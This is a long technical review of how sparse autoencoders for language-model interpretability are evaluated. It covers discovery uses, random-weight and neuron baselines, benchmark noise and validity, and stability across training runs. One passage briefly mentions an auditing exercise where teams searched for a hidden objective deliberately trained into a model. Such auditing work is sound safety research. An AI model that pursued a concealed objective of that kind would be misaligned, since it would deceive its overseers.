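Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that the negative results come from probing, steering and unlearning, tasks in which the researcher starts with a known concept and wants to detect or act on it. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts the researcher doesn't already have in mind. For example, a researcher can train a probe to detect whether a text mentions dogs, but only after deciding to look for dogs.

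Their main example comes from their earlier work on how many readers different news headlines attracted. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, picked out the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example, that headlines about protests attract more readers. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic modeling, prompting a language model, or using the embeddings without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

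Another example is Anthropic's 2025 work on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs, the researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on the model.

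Peng and colleagues point out that people can check a discovery without relying on the SAE. Suppose a latent for protests misses a third of the headlines about protests. It would fail as a detector, but it could still suggest a hypothesis, which a researcher could then test on headlines that a person or language model had labelled. Imperfect latents therefore do less harm in discovery than in probing or steering.

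The published version, *Position*, is more cautious about the other half of the argument. The original title included advice not to use SAEs "to Act on Known Concepts", which the new title omits. The abstract says only that SAEs "may be" less effective for that purpose. This caution seems wise given Jørgensen and Hansen's results.

The distinction explains the pattern of results fairly well, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a flaw in one of their datasets, which contrasted human writing with ChatGPT's, through an SAE latent that fired on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They then found that an ordinary probe, run over a large sample of general text, also responded most strongly to punctuation. Marks mentions an exercise in which teams had to find out what was wrong with a model that his group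 had given a hidden objective. Searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs.

SAEs may still have an advantage when there are several things to find, because a probe gives one direction per task while an SAE can offer a list of separate candidates. For instance, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on bad grammar in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On apparently mislabelled sentences, this latent was more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels.

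Marks also describes a use that fits neither of Peng and colleagues' categories, in which people know the concept but can't collect examples that isolate it. A model might say what it believes to be true, or what it expects the user to believe, and in most available data these could be the same. A probe trained on such data can't tell them apart, but a person who understood the latents might. One commenter replied that the problem is unlikely to arise in practice if people work hard to create data that separates the two, since interpretability would take a lot of effort too. An early success of this kind, removing gender from a classifier of professions without gender labels, now looks less impressive because deleting gendered words also works well.

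### A fair test of discovery

A test of discovery should measure how many true and useful things people find with an SAE that they would otherwise have missed. Researchers could train several hidden behaviors into a model, or choose a dataset in which they already know what predicts the outcome. They would then give the model or dataset to teams who don't know what to look for. Some teams would get an SAE and others the best alternatives, such as semantic search, clustering or a language model that reads the data directly. Every team would need the same time and budget, and the SAE teams' budget would have to cover training the SAE.

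Each team's score would be the share of planted facts it found, similar to Korenčić and colleagues' measure of how many useful topics a topic model recovers. The score should also count false leads. If someone tests 10,000 latents against an outcome at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will appear to predict it by chance. Each finding therefore has to be confirmed on fresh data, with labels that don't come from the SAE.

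Planted facts may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so some tests should use real questions with no known answer. Specialists could judge which confirmed findings were new to them, without knowing which method had produced each one. Peng and colleagues' headline study did part of this by testing for significance and asking raters about helpfulness.

The organizers would also have to vary the dictionary to learn anything about reconstruction metrics. Teams could use SAEs of the same size and L0 but different explained variance, or a Matryoshka SAE and a TopK SAE trained on the same activations. If the SAEs with better reconstruction led to more confirmed findings, explained variance would be a reasonable guide to choosing a dictionary for this purpose.

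## Random dictionaries and random networks as baselines

An interpretation score of 0.90 is hard to judge without knowing what a dictionary that had learned almost nothing would score. To measure this baseline, researchers either fix some of the SAE's weights at random values or train an ordinary SAE on an untrained network. If the baseline scores almost as high, a high score is poor evidence that training found the network's features.

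If a random baseline scores as well as a trained SAE, the metric is too easy to show whether the SAE learned anything, though it may still have done so.

### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic test had shown good reconstruction with few features recovered, also trained SAEs on real language models. Beside each ordinary SAE they trained three restricted ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns as usual.
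- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. Only the thresholds for firing and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 131,072 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B. They used 500 million tokens of web text to train each SAE.

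The paper reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on four metrics: explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing, measured with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure belongs to the frozen decoder and the other three to the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline achieved all four. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160:

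| Metric | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

"Match" is too strong a word for most of these results. The soft-frozen decoder leaves 45% more variance unexplained than the trained SAE, and with five latents its probes make nearly twice as many mistakes. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times and tested the differences across all three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs each, the tests could easily have missed other real differences.

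Editing with the soft-frozen decoder is the clearest tie, with no significant difference in any of the six comparisons. But in the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, about the score expected from changing nothing, so a tie there is uninformative. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the Gemma layer in the table.

### How much random directions can reconstruct

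Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's random directions to follow the spread of real activations, which partly accounts for its high explained variance. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

Even 0.43 is about what the size of the dictionary alone would give. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions usually has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with a given activation, in one direction or the other. But among 73,728 random directions, the best 160 have similarities averaging about 0.066. Suppose an SAE fires exactly those 160, each in proportion to its similarity. If s is the sum of their squared similarities, the best reconstruction of this kind explains a share of roughly

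s / (1 + s)

Here s is about 0.69, so the share is about 0.41. The calculation assumes the activations are pure noise, with no features to find. The same calculation gives 0.30 for Llama. The measured values with uniform directions were 0.43 and 0.40 for the two Gemma layers and 0.27 for Llama.

The agreement is partly luck, since real activations aren't noise and the encoder was trained. Still, an explained variance of 0.4 isn't evidence of learning in a dictionary of this size and sparsity. The trained SAE reaches 0.85, well above that, so it must have learned something about the data, though not necessarily the network's features.

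### What a frozen SAE can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of a direction's squared length free to be learned. Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The table adds their fully frozen and unrestricted decoders, all starting from uniform random directions:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Share of squared length that can be learned | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
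|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

They take the small differences between the three limits as evidence that probing and editing scores are insensitive to what the directions learn. The fully frozen row suggests that editing scores are sensitive to it, because letting the SAE learn just a tenth of each direction's squared length accounts for most of the improvement in both editing and explained variance.

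Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen latent almost certainly can't line up with a real feature, because the chance that any of the 73,728 latents starts within reach of a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. Their argument holds for an exact match, but a latent can still turn a long way towards the feature. In so many dimensions, a random direction starts at nearly 90 degrees to the feature. The soft-freezing limit allows a turn of 37 degrees, which leaves 53 degrees, or a cosine similarity of 0.6. By the same formula, a random direction has less than 1 chance in 10¹⁸⁰ of being that close.

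The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about features. But a similarity of 0.6 would have been a poor match in the synthetic test, and each latent still points mostly in an arbitrary direction. If the decoder's editing score equals the trained SAE's, we can't use that score to distinguish a rough approximation of a feature from an accurate one. The data support this conclusion better than the broader claim that random directions do just as well.

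The trained encoder also matters, because interpretation scores and sparse probing depend only on when and how strongly latents fire, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder affects these scores only by influencing how the encoder trains, so its good probing results are not very surprising.

The frozen encoder is a better control for those two metrics, and it scores lower on them. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretation score above 0.7, while the average for the trained SAE was 0.90. In probing with one latent, it kept about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to dictionary size, since among tens of thousands of latents a few will track almost any concept by chance, and sparse probing picks the best one.

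The interpretation test was also easy, as in the chess example, because GPT-4o mini had to distinguish 50 passages in which a latent fired from 50 random ones. A harder test might more clearly separate the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.87 (0.88 in the body of the paper), from the trained SAE, which scored 0.90.

### Training SAEs on random networks

All these experiments used trained networks, so even a random dictionary had meaningful activations to work with. Heap et al. instead trained ordinary SAEs on random networks. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions. One had the model's weights from before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers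 that represent each token when it enters and leaves the network.

Another control served as an example of complete failure. It kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, so the network couldn't tell one word from another.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and then did the fuzzing test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The random versions' explained variance was also generally much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the smallest models, the random versions had noticeably lower interpretation scores than the trained ones. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

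The latents in random networks are easy to describe because most of them respond to particular words. One fired on "papers", another on "tasks" and another on "small". A random network never learned what these words mean, but it turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, and an SAE can find that pattern. The judge was right that these latents are predictable, but that doesn't mean the network had learned a concept.

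A little algebra shows how this structure can survive random weights. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z is a list of strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same, so they are just as sparse. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments Heap et al. found signs that a random network can even make its activations look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

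They did find a measure that separates the networks. For each latent, they took the passages where it fired most strongly and calculated pₜ, the share of its total strength that fell on token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

With base-2 logarithms, a latent that fires on only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract latents. For example, one latent in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had a description about economic development and business. Entropy stayed low in random networks.

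The informative latents fire on many different words and still fit a short description. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the control had it too. Heap et al. found some informative latents in the trained model, whereas in the random versions, descriptions generally got worse as entropy rose. An average interpretation score hides this difference because a latent for "papers" counts as much as one for an abstract idea.

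### Why SAEBench found a clear difference

Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to make a similar comparison on Pythia-1B before and after training. SAEs on the trained network generally scored significantly higher on every metric except TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warn that TPP values may not be comparable between the two networks, because TPP depends on drops in probe accuracy and probes on the random network were much less accurate to begin with. They add that most of their metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same network.

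This contradicts Heap et al. less than it might seem to. Many SAEBench metrics test concepts such as the sentiment of a review, which a trained network represents much more clearly than a random one, so any reasonable dictionary should do better on the trained network. This is probably why the frozen encoder, despite its random weights, still beat guessing at sparse probing. SAEBench's result shows that its metrics depend on what the network has learned, but not how much of that the SAE has separated into the right latents.

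The results on the interpretation score are harder to reconcile, because both teams used a version of it. They may disagree partly because they had different standards, since a difference can be statistically significant but small compared with the gap between a trained network and the control. The random networks also differed. Karvonen and colleagues apparently used the initial weights, which Heap et al. found to resemble the trained model less than weights randomized at the trained model's scale.

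### The network's own neurons

A random dictionary is easy to beat. The network's own neurons are a more demanding baseline, because the network computes with them and they need no extra training. They also have the same form as an SAE's dictionary. When a neuron fires, it adds its activation times a fixed vector to the network's running state, just as an SAE's decoder adds a latent's strength times its direction to its reconstruction. If neurons are as sparse and as easy to understand as latents, the SAE needs some other advantage to be worth using.

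In 2023, neurons seemed to be a weak baseline. Cammarata recalls that the rater in Bricken and colleagues' study gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's recent estimate is very different. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B examined what makes neurons fire, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90% of the halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These percentages depend on how one treats weak firing and what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so someone who included weaker examples might count several topics instead of one. Cammarata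 acknowledges this and warns against treating the figure as precise or optimizing it.

Shone and Dunlap based their figure of about 1%, for cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once, on what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes "John" more likely both in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't include "John", but the neuron contributes the same thing both times. The figure doesn't rule out neurons that contribute different concepts on different occasions, such as when their activation is positive and when it is negative.

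The 90% and the 1% therefore measure different things, and neither is comparable with the SAE scores above. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports the closest match. A judge given written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so this test has the same weakness as the SAE test. A more demanding test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong firing token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

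Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. According to inneratom-ai, that leaves 320 active neurons in each layer, more than the 20 to 200 latents at which researchers usually compare SAEs. The model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its neurons on any token. In the Gemma 3 models, which use all their neurons, inneratom-ai had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of them to hold the loss to the same rise. Arora and colleagues found neurons as sparse as SAEs, but not every network is easy to describe with a few neurons.

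Neurons have done reasonably well on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by when they fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. SAE probes also tended to do worse than ordinary probes, so beating a trained classifier may be too high a standard for either neurons or SAE latents. A fairer test would compare SAE latents with neurons from the same model, using no labelled examples for either.

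Bricken and colleagues' blind rating of latents and neurons is still a good design for testing readability. Anyone repeating it on a current model would need to include weak activations as well as strong ones, and to judge both by what causes them and how they affect the output.

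## Repeating the measurement: noise and validity in SAE benchmarks

Developers often score each SAE once and prefer the one with the highest score. This works only if the score is reliable and valid. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the tests in SAEBench by scoring the same SAE repeatedly, tracking scores during training, and using synthetic data with known features. Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, TPP and SCR.

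The six include sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after its publication. It uses the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, while the original version uses five datasets.

### One SAE, five scores

Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, and ran each test on it five times with different random seeds. The seed affects choices such as which latents the interpretation test samples. The SAE never changed, so any difference between runs is noise from the test itself:

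| Test | Average score | Variation between runs | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

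The variation is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their average. This makes TPP look especially noisy because its scores are close to zero, and it makes the probing tests look more stable because guessing already scores about 0.5.

RAVEL's score is steady partly because it averages two measures whose variations cancel out. One measures how well an edit changes the intended fact, and the other how well it preserves the other facts. Each varied by 2.5% to 2.8%, but their average varied by only 0.2%, so one must have risen when the other fell. Presumably, a stronger edit changes both the intended fact and the others more.

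The right-hand column is more useful to someone comparing two SAEs. Suppose they score 0.800 and 0.805 on sae-probes, with one run each. The standard deviation of a single score, s, is about 0.002, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × s, or 0.0028. If s were exact, the gap would have to exceed 1.96 times that, or 0.0055, to meet the usual 95% standard. But s comes from only five runs, so the multiplier has to be larger:

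minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

This gives 0.008, so the gap of 0.005 is too small to show that either SAE is better. Averaging three runs of each SAE would lower the threshold to about 2.3s, or 0.0045, and the gap would just pass. (The paper gives 1.6s for three runs, but its own formula gives 2.3s.)

Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench metric to be deterministic and reproducible. A fixed random seed achieves this but only hides the noise, because another seed would still give a different score.

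Even a reliable difference shows only that one trained SAE scores higher than another. Training both designs again might reverse the order.

### Scores during training

Chanin trained four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, with 50 or 100 active latents, on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, probing and interpretation scores rose steadily. TPP scores rose for all four SAEs with ten or fewer latents removed, but fell for all four with 50 or more removed.

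SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with only ten latents removed. The steeper decline was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 from 100 million tokens to the end of training, which is three times the minimum reliable difference. A developer who relied on this score would have stopped training early.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) also found that SCR did not improve steadily as SAE training data increased from 5 million to 500 million tokens, and that TPP hardly changed.

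A score that falls during training doesn't necessarily mean the metric is bad, though Chanin regards it as a clear sign. Training only guarantees progress on the training objective, which can favour merged features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier experiment, an SAE that started with the correct features moved away from them when its L0 was too low, so a valid score should have fallen. A decline is therefore suspicious, but showing that the metric is at fault requires data with known features.

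A second experiment tested whether the scores can separate similar SAEs, which is what developers usually need. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many inner groups of latents each training step used. Each variant had three training runs with different seeds and nine usable checkpoints per run. For each metric, Chanin then calculated how much of the variation came from the choice of variant:

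share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

Here V_variant is the variance between the variants' average scores, V_seed is the variance between training runs of one variant, and V_checkpoint is the variance within a run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

Only seven of 34 metrics passed that mark. Chanin classes four of them as reconstruction metrics, although one, with a share of 0.78, is the proportion of latents that ever fire. The other three (explained variance, squared error and cosine similarity) measure almost the same thing and scored 0.39 or 0.40. The other metrics that passed were RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes, at 0.25 to 0.27. The effect on the language model's loss fell below the mark at 0.16, as did SCR with ten latents removed, at 0.09.

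For nine metrics, each of the three seeds had a different winner. This is not surprising, since chance alone would produce about 13 such metrics. But the nine include SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, so a developer who trained each variant once could easily have picked a winner on those two by luck.

The metrics' rankings also agreed less when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Neither figure is precise, because rankings of four SAEs are crude and many of the metrics are the same test at different settings. Still, SAEBench seems much like the coherence scores for topic models, which can separate good topics from junk but not one well-tuned model from another.

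### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

To test whether the scores are valid, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality, and used a synthetic benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. A program generates each activation as follows:

1. It picks which features are present, with some weak correlations between them. The most common have a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%.
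2. It enforces a hierarchy on about two thirds of the features, such as animal, dog and golden retriever. A specific feature can be present only if the more general one is, and alternatives such as "dog" and "bird" exclude each other.
3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, multiplies the directions by their strengths and adds everything up. An activation contains 34 features on average.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the network has features. Two scores compare them with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then takes the average:

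MCC = (1/n) × Σᵢ |wᵢ · dᵢ|

where n is the number of pairs, wᵢ is a latent's direction and dᵢ is the direction of its paired feature, both of length one. The other score, F1, measures whether a latent fires when its feature is present and stays silent otherwise.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite poor explained variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but did poorly on both scores. This matches what Cao and colleagues found in GPT-2, where matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but were the hardest to interpret.

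In experiments on synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more. Explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit, where it rose even though the design recovered the features less well. Matching pursuit can apparently use accidental overlaps between unrelated directions to fit what its earlier latents missed.

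The best design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained on labelled activations averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect those features more accurately. These data are also less demanding than Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test. By the same rule of thumb from compressed sensing, identifying 34 active features out of 16,384 takes about 210 dimensions (before the constant factor), and the data have 768.

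### Comparing the tests with the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this benchmark, in five designs with seven L0 values each, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might ask whether one feature is present, or a combination such as "either of these two". Combinations matter because a concept like "the letter L" may correspond to separate features for the capital and the small letter. These are the rank correlations between the test scores and the two measures of truth:

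| Test | With MCC | With F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing scores track MCC fairly well but saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can identify a poor SAE but can't show which of two decent ones is better.

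SCR with ten latents removed correlates with MCC about as well as some of the probing tests do. But Chanin built a perfect SAE by hand, from the true directions and strengths of 4,096 features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs generally had lower SCR scores.

One possible reason is that SCR always removes the same number of latents. A perfect dictionary may hold the unwanted concept in one or two latents, so removing more only does damage, whereas an SAE that spreads the concept over many latents benefits from more removals. SAEBench mainly reports results for 20 removals, where the correlation with MCC was still positive. The correlation of −0.64 therefore doesn't describe its main results, but the perfect dictionary ranked low at a similar setting, which is a serious problem.

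TPP's results are no better. TPP had no correlation with MCC when ten latents were removed. With 500 removed, the correlation was good, but it was even higher (0.71) when the test used features the SAEs were not expected to have latents for.

Chanin counts a test as successful if it follows either MCC or F1, which is generous because the two can disagree. As L0 rises, MCC tends to hold steady or improve, while F1 falls in most designs because latents fire when they shouldn't.

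The case for Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench rested partly on SCR and TPP. It holds up reasonably well without them, because SynthSAEBench also favours Matryoshka SAEs and compares them directly with known features.

In another check, Chanin shuffled the dictionary of a real SAE, so that every latent fired exactly as before but had some other latent's direction. The interpretation score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857, while RAVEL dropped from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. Two of the steadier tests therefore can't detect a completely scrambled dictionary, although SCR can despite its faults.

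### Why reconstruction error is so steady

Reconstruction error separated SAEs more cleanly than any other metric in the audit. In the experiment with four very different SAEs, their differences in squared error were about 14 times as large as the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for the interpretation score.

Reconstruction error is an average over a large number of activations, and it needs no labelled concepts, probes or language model as judge. Training also minimizes it directly. Much of its appeal is probably that a developer who makes a small change to an SAE can see at once whether the error went down, while other metrics may show only noise.

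But a metric can be reliable without being valid. In all three training runs, the Matryoshka variant with one inner group had the best squared error, and the variant with two groups had the best sae-probes score with five latents. Both metrics were consistent, so repeating the measurement can't show which of them is right.

In his summary for practitioners, Chanin rates the validity of reconstruction metrics as "high" but gives no correlation to support this. SynthSAEBench suggests otherwise, at least for comparisons between designs, because the design with the best reconstruction on that benchmark recovered the features poorly.

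### Limits of the audit

Chanin's training experiments cover one layer of one language model. They use three seeds, the minimum for separating the sources of variation, so the estimated share from each source is imprecise. The synthetic benchmark assumes that every feature is a single direction, and nobody knows how closely its feature hierarchy and correlations resemble those in a real network. The benchmark's results also depended on its settings. Across three altered versions, with five trained SAEs each, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

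The interpretation score and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin couldn't compare them with known features. The audit also leaves out absorption and unlearning, so it neither confirms nor undermines SAEBench's reported advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on absorption.

Chanin is also an author of SAEBench and helped implement its absorption test. The other authors don't seem to have published a reply. In the original paper, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that some metrics were noisy because they covered few concepts, but named SCR as one that showed clear differences between designs. Comparing SAEs at several levels of sparsity, as they recommend, helps distinguish progress from noise, but it can't fix a test that ranks a perfect dictionary below flawed ones.

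### Latents that recur between training runs

One can also repeat the training and compare the dictionaries themselves, as researchers did with topic models to test whether the same topics reappeared. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

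In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared between training runs. In smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and after nine training runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Unshared latents had lower interpretation scores on average, but many were easy to describe, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone who trains a single SAE probably misses many such latents, and can't discover this by examining the latents it does contain.

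The 30% figure may overstate the problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, by a looser standard that used only dictionary directions. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents.

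The unstable latents also lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs seem to divide this region differently each time, which is less worrying than if their directions were random.

This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that almost all of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 were unstable. Both results may be right, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents from a dictionary of 16,384, and these samples would contain few of the top 50.

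Reconstruction metrics reveal little of this instability. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already fairly close to the full SAE's, but only 2% of latents had a strict match in the full SAE. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly the same, and 29% of latents matched.

### Should consistency be a score?

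Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely measure and report consistency. If latents change from run to run, other teams can't replicate findings about them, and someone has to label every new dictionary from scratch. Consistency also matters when a company publishes an SAE trained on private data, since outsiders can't check the latents against that data.

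Song and colleagues propose using the MCC formula to compare two trained dictionaries. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 on language model activations, which the team takes as evidence that high consistency is achievable. This doesn't directly contradict Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the 0.80 is an average similarity and the 30% is the share of latents above a similarity threshold. If every latent had a partner with a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69 and the share above 0.7 would be zero. The two teams do disagree about whether TopK is more consistent than the standard ReLU design. Song and colleagues found that it was in synthetic data, while Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent in GPT-2.

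In the same synthetic data, runs were more consistent with each other when the SAEs recovered the true features better. That is encouraging, but the data had only 16 features in eight dimensions, and the SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were true features.

A dictionary can be consistent across training runs and still be wrong. Principal component analysis always gives the same directions for the same activations, yet few researchers would call those directions the network's features. A developer could also start all the SAEs from the same weights, which would raise their consistency score without improving the latents. Consistency checks are therefore most useful for finding latents that appear in only one run out of many, which researchers should hesitate to build explanations on.

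A latent can also be unreliable within a single SAE. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that latents in TopK SAEs, especially rare ones, can stop firing when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. This may happen because the latent was barely among the k strongest, so a small change pushes it out. As SAEs grow, this reliability can get worse while reconstruction improves. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends that researchers report not only reconstruction loss but also stability across seeds, duplicate latents and latents that never fire.

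## When a score becomes the target

A score that is a fair guide to quality can become a worse one once people use it to choose or train models. This is Goodhart's law, usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hoyle and colleagues quoted it in 2021 when they asked whether the law applied to topic coherence.

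The law covers several problems that need different remedies:

- Selection on noise. The candidate with the highest score is usually partly lucky, so its quality is lower than its score suggests.
- Leaving the tested range. Researchers check a score against human judgement on ordinary candidates. Optimization then produces unusual ones, for which the relationship may not hold.
- Training on the score. Training changes the model in whatever way raises the score, whether or not that improves quality.

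### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.4, about what NPMI managed with people's ratings of single topics. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, then

expected quality = 0.4 × score

The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring candidate's expected quality is 1.0 standard deviation above average. A developer who could choose by quality directly would expect 2.5. The top-scoring candidate has about a one in seven chance of being worse than the average candidate.

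Selection still helps here, and selecting from more candidates helps more. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's score rises to about 3.9 and its expected quality to 1.5. But the gap between the two also grows, so the score becomes more misleading.

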